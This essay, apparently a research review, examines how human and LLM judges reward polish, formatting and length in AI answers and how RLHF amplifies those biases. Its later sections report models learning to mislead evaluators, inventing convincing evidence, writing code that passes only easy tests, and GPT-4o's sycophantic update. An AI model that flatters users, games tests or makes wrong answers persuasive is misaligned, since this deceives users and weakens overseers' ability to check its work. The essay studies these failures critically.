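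Soumik calls the LLM judges' preference for Markdown a bias because human readers do not share it, but that conclusion may be premature. Across the full set of 50 questions, the judges' preference was generally strong for mathematics and factual questions and weak for creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for the factual questions and had no overall preference for creative ones. As Soumik acknowledges, the preference was strong roughly where headings and lists should help a human reader. An LLM judge could be right to reward them on that reader's behalf, but only if people understand the formatted version better, which the study did not measure.

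Asking the LLM judges to reason step by step reduced their preference for Markdown in some cases. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. At least part of these two judges' preference therefore depended on how they made the comparison.

Soumik also tested padding by having a model expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add detail but no new facts. A score of 0 again means no preference, and a positive score means a preference for the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12.

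The same five judges then compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and each chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The Llama and Gemini models could thus recognise when extra length was useful, yet they still tended to reward it when it added nothing. In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, however, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original, which weakens that test. The length tests used only LLM judges, so they can't show whether people also reward padding.

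### Measuring what readers gain

Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still urging arenas to do so. A trial of bold text would be simple, because a program could remove the bold from one of the two answers at random, without changing a word, before the voter saw them.

About 400 comparisons between otherwise identical answers would give a good chance of detecting a 57% preference, and about 2,900 would do the same for a 52.6% preference. Compar:IA has collected roughly 6,500 decisive French votes a month since it opened, so the larger test would take about two weeks there, or somewhat longer if many votes came from the same people.

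Such a trial would show whether bold text wins votes, but not whether it helps readers. To measure that, researchers could give each reader one version of an answer, take it away, and ask what the homeowner should do about the breaker and why. Half of the answers would contain a planted mistake for readers to find, as in the proposed test with programmers. This part is practical, since Wu and Aji have already had crowdworkers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*. A separate group would choose the version they preferred.

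To test length, the researchers would compare a short answer with two longer versions of equal length, one padded and one with useful information added. If people chose the padded version over the short one, they would be rewarding length that added nothing useful. If they preferred only the informative version to the short one, the length coefficient in arena votes would probably reflect completeness, and arenas should stop adjusting for it.

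The clearest evidence for the information view of formatting would be that readers of the formatted version understood more and caught at least as many mistakes. If readers preferred that version without understanding more or catching more mistakes, adjusting for formatting would be justified.

Formatting could also improve understanding while making mistakes harder to catch. The homeowner might use the headings to skip to the recommendation without reading the explanation, where they might have noticed that nobody had mentioned the wire.

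## Do checking and expertise bring judgement back to content?

The contrast between SciArena's researchers and Search Arena's public voters fits the conditional view, but the two sites differed in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive. A more direct test is to give judges the means to check an AI system's answers and see how they respond when an answer is wrong.

Checking can fail even when presentation cues play no part. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) explains that people may accept a false claim from the system or overlook a problem that the system missed. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

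A judge could read "fit a 20-amp breaker" in plain type, with no headings or model name, consider every word carefully, and still lean towards that advice because it was the answer on the screen. Automation bias overlaps with the effect of a provenance label, since the judge has to believe that a machine is involved. But an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), suggests that the answer itself can mislead people. Humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whichever source the label named.

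### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. They recruited 192 people online and gave them each four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants guessed the answer, questioned GPT-3.5 (an early ChatGPT model), and then gave a final answer.

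Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it each person's four questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three correctly. Participants could not look anything up, but the instructions taught them ways to detect the model's errors, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself.

Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still reliably below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. After the conversation, the odds they gave to its answer had typically grown about 4.5 times when it was right and 2.2 times when it was wrong.

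Half of the participants first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall, the arguments gave no reliable advantage, partly because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a ten-point gain on those would raise the total score by 2.5 points. An overseer may care much more about accuracy on those questions than about the total score.

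Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. In another 40, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together an answer from its replies, or both. People therefore caught about a fifth of the model's mistakes in the way the researchers had hoped. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong, or one that was good at deceiving people.

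### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task, and paid them to answer 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

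| Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First experiment, before talking to the model | 55% |
| First experiment, after talking to the model | 69% |
| First experiment, after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Second experiment, model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second experiment, the same with AI-written research questions | 73% |
| Second experiment, online research only (10 people) | 73% |
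| Model alone, both experiments | 75% |

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. Participants who found support for any of the model's claims may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

The circuit-breaker answer shows how this could happen. A diligent homeowner looks up the kettle's wattage, the toaster's wattage and the breaker's rating, and finds that all three are right. None of these searches leads to the thickness of the wire, because the answer never mentions it. Suppose such details check out in 95% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. A judge who was 75% confident that the answer was good should then be only 76% confident, but three successful checks probably feel like much stronger evidence than that.

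Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 went wrong on exactly the questions where the most accessible web pages are misleading, in which case even an unbiased researcher would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Comparing the results with those of people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help separate the two explanations.

Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people, whose average score was about the same as everyone else's but whose individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of those 106 clustered around the model's score of 75%, as they would if most people usually accepted its answers. GPT-4's answers may have held the best researchers back. This possibility is worth testing, but the comparison can't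 establish it because the group had only ten people and was not part of the random assignment.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who consulted a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers thought careful questioning of the model had contributed.

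Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer questioning was associated with worse results on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers found no such relationship on a reading-comprehension test.

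This suggests that many people answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. People can beat the model this way without being able to detect its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the model is right on 75% of those 30 and of the other 70. Answering the 30 and deferring on the rest gives 30 + 52.5, or about 83 correct. Now suppose a newer model also scores 75, but its correct answers include all 30 that the person knows. The same strategy then gives 75 correct, the same as the model alone.

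The link between long conversations and wrong answers is weak evidence by itself, because people ask more about questions they find hard. They could have done badly on those questions even if every message helped. But the explanation fits the newer experiments, where Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that participants knew little about, and the advantage over the model disappeared.

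The claim that checking brings judges back to content is therefore too broad for the conditional view. Whether judges check seems to matter less than whether they know something the system doesn't, or at least know what to look for.

### How professionals fare

Professionals should have that kind of knowledge, and most of the controlled evidence about them comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested classification, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, as also reported in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*.

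Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right and a large difference when it was wrong, which supports the conditional view. Yet even the very experienced readers misclassified more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Some of the gap between right and wrong suggestions could come from the right ones raising scores. But wrong suggestions can also lower scores. In an older study, wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had read correctly without it.

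*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also found that clinicians were less accurate with wrong AI predictions than with none. The 259 American clinicians in the experiment made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. With wrong predictions, they more often treated patients who didn't need it and more often failed to treat those who did.

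Doctors may trust an AI system even when they see evidence against it. Digital Health Insights describes a 2026 study with a fictitious disease, in which an AI had wrongly sorted patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The doctors saw results that contradicted the classification but still tended to trust it. They didn't have to look for this evidence, so lack of time or access is unlikely to explain their trust.

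Experts have particular trouble spotting omissions, as the homeowner did. In one study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), clinicians who compared medical notes with the source documents found 50.4% of the omissions. In another, twelve radiologists caught 61.8% of missing words on average. Missing words are easier to notice, though, because the rest of the sentence can reveal them.

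Clinicians' choices about AI-drafted replies to patients show the same weakness. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts clinicians used, against a comparison rate of 0.69, so they were avoiding many of the bad drafts. But a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used were failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling the patient when to seek urgent care. An automated system counted the errors, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern.

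Professionals sometimes miss errors that anyone could find. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, leading conferences on machine learning and computer security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Invented references have also got past judges. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

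Looking up a reference takes a minute or two and no special knowledge, so most likely nobody looked. Reviewers may not think checking the reference list is their job. These cases therefore show what experts let through in practice, but they are poor evidence about what experts can detect.

According to Naito, reviewers can check every output properly only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs doesn't exceed the time they have. A reviewer with 40 hours and 200 reports that need 30 minutes each can check 80 of them properly or give all 200 an inadequate 12 minutes. Better AI doesn't necessarily help, because people check less when errors are rare and so miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

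Ordinary users may also check less when an output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a Claude model to classify user behaviour in 9,830 conversations from one week. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced documents, apps, code or similar outputs, users were more likely to specify what they wanted. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points).

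Polish is only one possible reason for these modest differences. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that users may test the result outside the chat. A user who runs a program to see whether it works is checking its content, but the conversation would not show this.

Human review can help a great deal if it comes at the right points. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social-science studies from start to finish, and 72% of the runs had a critical failure. The rate fell to 16% when fixed code replaced the model for data processing and statistics, and people had to approve the research question, the method and publication. A smaller follow-up suggested that the approvals and the fixed code each contributed. The experiment did not measure how people reached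 their decisions, so it can't show that they judged by content.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the source of an output is the easiest remedy, and it should prevent the leniency towards bad arguments that a human label produced. But it would not have helped in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where wrong advice did harm under either label. Hiding the source also takes useful information away from a judge who has learned which model makes fewer mistakes. A sensible compromise, which the label experiments did not test, would be to reveal the source after the first verdict, let the judge revise that verdict, and record both.

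More direct evidence supports having judges answer before they see the AI's answer. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, however, participants gave their own estimate first and still moved towards the model's wrong answers. In the first experiment, they began at 55%, barely better than guessing, so they had little knowledge of their own to set against the model's answer. This remedy probably suits experts better than novices. It also makes judges do the work that the AI was supposed to save, and they may then defend a mistaken first answer.

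A related idea is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Among the 259 clinicians, withholding wrong predictions restored much of the lost accuracy, but they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The undertreatment appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a hospital's system would have to estimate this.

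When annotators mark errors separately from overall preference, a developer can see whether a low rating reflects a mistake or a matter of taste. But annotators can still miss errors, as crowdworkers did in Hosking and colleagues' study.

A list of specific things to check might work better, particularly for omissions. The evidence so far comes from LLM judges. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers removed one fact from each of a set of clinical notes. With the best of eight ordinary ways of asking for omissions, an LLM judge flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, so it could barely tell them apart. When a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, the figures were 24.6% and 2.7%.

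Whether such lists help depends on who writes them. The AI-written research questions in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues did not help, and among the first 67 participants they slightly reduced accuracy, from 74% to 72%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. An electrician could write a checklist for questions about breakers that always included "Is the wire thick enough?", but someone would have to pay for the electrician's time.

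Paying for accuracy has had disappointing results. In the first experiment, half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no detectable effect. The bonus was unusual, though, because it depended on whether another model became more accurate by imitating the participant's questions. The second experiment offered its later participants a more natural incentive of $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose during their research. They also had different instructions from the earlier participants, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the money. Paying for correct verdicts also requires knowing which verdicts are correct, which is the larger obstacle in practice.

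Planting known errors avoids that problem. If a manager slips 60 faulty outputs into the queue and reviewers catch 30, the manager knows that they catch about half. If the same reviewers also found 25 genuine errors, they probably missed about 25 more, provided that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used this method to test AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. The test did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well.

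Planted errors are therefore a tested way to measure detection. They might also keep reviewers alert by making errors seem less rare, but that is only a reasonable hope. The drawbacks include the time reviewers spend on fake cases and the risk that a planted error escapes into real use. Results from planted errors may also not carry over to real work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the method of listing facts raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes in the planted test, but on 22.4% of real notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong.

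### Detection at different levels of time and expertise

The most useful evidence would be how often judges with different amounts of time and knowledge detect the same planted errors. Laypeople, people with some training and specialists could each have one, five or twenty minutes per output. Half would see a polished version and half a plain one. Another group at each level would answer the original question in the same time without seeing any AI output, to show whether people at that level avoid the mistake on their own.

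To keep the cost down, researchers could start with only the two extremes, laypeople given one minute and specialists given twenty. They would need about 780 judgements of faulty outputs in each of the four groups, as in the proposed test of confident openings. With an equal number of sound outputs to measure false alarms, the specialists would need about 1,040 hours in total, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a study.

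The result would favour the conditional view if polish lowered error detection only among the hurried laypeople, and the substitution view if it also lowered error detection among the specialists.

The specialists might instead catch 45% of the errors in both versions, while 80% of specialists who never saw the AI's answer avoided the same mistakes. Presentation would then make no difference, but the specialists who saw the answer would still be approving errors they would not have made themselves.

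## What training on these judgements does to a model

A specialist who overlooks a mistake approves one bad output, but a judgement used to train a reward model affects every answer the reward model later scores. A preference too weak to matter in one rating can therefore change how a model writes.

Suppose again that judges choose an answer with headings over an otherwise identical one 60% of the time, so that headings add about 0.41 to its score, and that a model uses headings in half of its answers before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual form of RLHF, which favours high rewards but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β gives more weight to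 reward relative to staying close to the original model.

If headings add 0.41 to the reward of every answer, the odds that the model uses them rise from 1 to about 1.5^β. At β = 1, the model uses headings in 60% of its answers, which matches the judges' preference. That share rises to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, even though the judges' preference is unchanged.

### Keeping the best of 16

A developer can also optimise without further training, by having the model write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. This simpler case shows how much the preference lowers quality.

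Suppose a rater's score is quality plus 0.3 times polish. Polish could be formatting, or the assertive tone that went with higher ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. It has a standard deviation of 1 across a model's answers to a prompt. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean (1.766 before rounding). The winning answer's average gain in a feature is then

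gain = 1.766 × (covariance of the feature with the score) / (standard deviation of the score)

If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard deviation is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.044. The gain in quality is then 1.766 × 1 / 1.044 = 1.69, and the gain in polish is 1.766 × 0.3 / 1.044 = 0.51. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the score's standard deviation falls to about 0.361. The gain in quality then falls to 1.766 × 0.04 / 0.361 = 0.20, and the gain in polish rises to 1.766 × 0.3 / 0.361 = 1.47.

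| Standard deviation of quality | Gain in quality | Gain in polish | Gain in quality if raters ignored polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.51 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.35 |

The raters are the same in both rows, but their preference for polish eliminates 4% of the possible gain in quality in the first row and about 45% in the second.

Answers vary little in quality when a question is so easy that all of them are good, and the extra polish then does little harm. Quality also varies little when all the answers share a mistake. If all 16 answers to the homeowner recommend the larger breaker, selection can only return the most polished version of that dangerous advice. Mistakes that raters can't see have a similar effect. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 but raters give it a weight of only 0.2, selection again misses about 45% of the possible gain.

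These figures assume that quality and polish are normally distributed and independent, and that the scores match the raters' verdicts exactly. Independence matters most, because it guarantees that selection never lowers quality. If more polished answers tend to be worse, selection can lower quality, and in the second row it does so once the correlation between quality and polish is below about −0.67.

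Full training also differs from selection because it changes the model. After one round the model writes more polished answers, and the next round starts from there. If the first rounds bring the improvements that raters can easily see, later rounds may resemble the second row of the table more than the first.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for both methods. A trait becomes more common exactly when it tends to go with high reward among the answers the model already gives. When optimisation is weak, comparing the average reward of answers with and without the trait is enough to predict whether it will spread. When optimisation is strong, the highest scores matter more, so comparing averages can miss a trait that has a below-average reward but spreads because a few answers with it score extremely well.

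### Reward models that exaggerate raters' tastes

Reward models have tended to rely on presentation more than the people whose judgements they were trained on. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, each in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown. In one pair, the correct answer stated that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect answer was identical except that it said "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect answer.

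In RM-Bench, one of the best reward models of the time picked the correct answer in only 46.6% of pairs when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, slightly worse than guessing. RM-Bench did not ask people which answer in each pair they preferred, so it can't show whether the reward models had copied a human preference for elaborate style or exaggerated it.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared preference models, including reward models and LLM judges, with human judges. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and paired each with a version that lacked the added feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

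For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. For lists, which both strongly preferred, they differed only about 15% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 pairs from the data that had trained the reward models. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A slight preference in the data had thus become a strong one in the models. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices, but at −0.12 with the choices of people who judged the rewritten pairs.

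Annotators may have wanted the technical knowledge that often comes with technical terms, just as arena voters may have wanted the completeness that often comes with length. But the terms are easier for a reward model to detect than the knowledge. When GPT-4o added jargon without adding knowledge, people could distinguish the two, but the reward models mostly couldn't.

LLM judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with LLM judges to avoid human bias could therefore end up with a more flattering model.

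Larger reward models seem to rely less on length as they train on more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Early in training, a model identified the answer with more votes 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy kept rising when the answer with more votes was shorter and stayed about the same when it was longer.

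The models tended to rely less on length and Markdown as the researchers added data and parameters, but even the largest models still relied on these features more than the voters did.

More data and parameters also made the models better at rejecting well-written answers with planted errors, but more data did not help them predict what Chatbot Arena's voters or GPT-4 would prefer. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect this is partly because those judges reward style that the larger models have learned to discount. Adjusting for style changed the results for both kinds of judge, but hardly changed them for trained annotators who worked under strict quality control.

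The improvement probably depends on the data including enough cases in which raters chose a plain answer, because a reward model can learn from those cases that length is an unreliable guide. If raters had almost always chosen the longer answer, more of their judgements would only have reinforced the model's preference for length.

### An early experiment on misleading answers

A model that gets better at winning approval for wrong answers is a larger problem than one that wastes people's time with padding. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such models. Later work has cast serious doubt on their striking results.

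In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's evaluations of such arguments and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which option was right.

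In the second task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the code on their own tests. In a pilot study, such evaluators had usually written two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

The false-positive rate is how often evaluators approved a wrong output. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

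| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators seemed to be trying at least as hard, since they spent the full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time on the programs from the trained model.

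After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models with rewards for correct answers, which for programs meant passing all the tests. Correctness increased, and false positives rose much less than in the main runs. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

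In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claims. One problem was that the reward model trained on evaluations of arguments was not given the passage, so it could not check an argument against the text and had little basis for scoring it except how convincing it sounded.

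The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, although one failed replication doesn't settle whether they hold in the other two settings. They may be better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check the answers. The human evaluators could check little more, since three minutes is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Even before the model was trained, they were wrong about 40% of the time on questions with two options.

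Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) provides newer evidence for a related claim. It found that training models to change a listener's beliefs, and rewarding them only for how far those beliefs moved, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. But this reward is more extreme than ordinary approval, and few developers deliberately train assistants for persuasion alone.

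### Two releases in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that is, inclined to flatter and agree with users. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

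OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report a test of the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

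OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. The trial users were the same kind of judge as those whose ratings had helped train the model, so their approval could not reveal a fault that came from pleasing users like them.

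Sycophancy can affect both the presentation and the content of an answer. A model might praise the homeowner for a clever question, which affects presentation, or agree that a larger breaker would be fine, which changes the content. User ratings could reward both in the same way.

In the other case, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April and reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. The version people could download was different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

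LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The model also fell in the ranking when LMArena extended style control to emoji and sentiment. In general, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. AI News reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

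This is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes. It does not show whether the tuning affected the accuracy of the content, for better or worse, because the comparison between the two versions was based on votes.

Developers can also use arenas to select among whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the arena in the month or so before Llama 4. If 27 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the average. A developer who published only that score would overstate the model's quality. The count does not show how Meta used the results.

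Singh and colleagues also found that when they raised the share of arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain could be a real improvement on the kinds of questions arena users ask. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena's *Our Response* disputed some of their claims. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now require developers to confirm in writing that a model they test before release is identical to the one they intend to release.

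### Correcting the reward

One remedy is to give reward models more examples in which the worse answer has the more appealing presentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which was still labelled the worse of the two. A reward model that scores answers higher for jargon gets such a pair wrong, so further training on these pairs weakens the preference.

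After the extra training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general test. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so the training made them favour both too little.

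Matching people is also a limited goal, because people may prefer lists that don't help them understand an answer or find its mistakes.

In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards often favoured agreeing with the user, and this bias changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start, while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible. But their measure of agreement does not account for whether the user is right, so a developer would need another way to identify false beliefs.

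Both remedies require the developer to name the feature in advance. A model that no longer gains from jargon may still gain from bold text or a friendly tone, and a developer who does not measure those will miss the change. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* combines a reward for how a model persuades with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model. Together these could improve both the models' conduct and their persuasiveness, so a correction does not always reduce performance on the original goal.

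A more thorough remedy is to reward something other than an opinion. A program can run code against tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or check a formal proof step by step. None of these procedures gives credit for headings or a confident tone. (A developer could also reward a model for winning debates, but that signal would again depend on a judge.)

A test measures only what its designer included. Tone could not affect the two easy tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but the model still learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in this kind of reward a specification failure, meaning that the developer has written down the wrong goal. In the kitchen example, a program that checked only the arithmetic would confirm that the appliances draw 20 amps and give full marks to an answer that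 recommends the larger breaker.

Correct answers can also come with poor explanations. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right option, its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Overseers need explanations that are both accurate and clear, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't encourage either quality.

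### How much training still depends on preferences

The damage from biased ratings depends on how much of a model's training uses them. That share doesn't seem to be public for the leading models of 2026. The available descriptions, mostly from 2025, list what went into training but not the proportions.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists several criteria for answers, including whether they are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour and liked by users, but does not give their weights. Meta described a short stage of training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning that concentrated on harder prompts. It then used a light stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, to address remaining problems with response quality. Alibaba's Qwen team used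 WorldPM, which it had developed, in its own RLHF and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal evaluations.

All three companies therefore still used preferences, but probably more for advice, tone and creative writing, which usually lack the tests and known answers available for code and mathematics. Lambert thinks style is the most compelling way to understand what RLHF contributes, and gives the lists, line breaks and emoji of modern chatbots as examples. If so, human taste may most influence the features that later raters see first.

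Human preference can still matter when it makes up only part of the reward. In the earlier case where quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, if half of the reward comes from a perfect test of quality and half from the rater's score, the total is quality plus 0.15 times polish. Selecting the best of 16 then raises quality by 0.28 instead of 0.20, and polish by 1.06 instead of 1.47. Halving the raters' share reduces the gain in polish by only 28%. If their share falls to a tenth, the gain in polish drops to 0.26 and the gain in quality is 0.35, nearly the maximum possible.

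This calculation applies only to answers that a test can also score. For advice about a circuit breaker, all of the reward may still come from human or LLM judges, even if the model learned most of its mathematics from proofs and known answers.

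## Does debate protect the judge?

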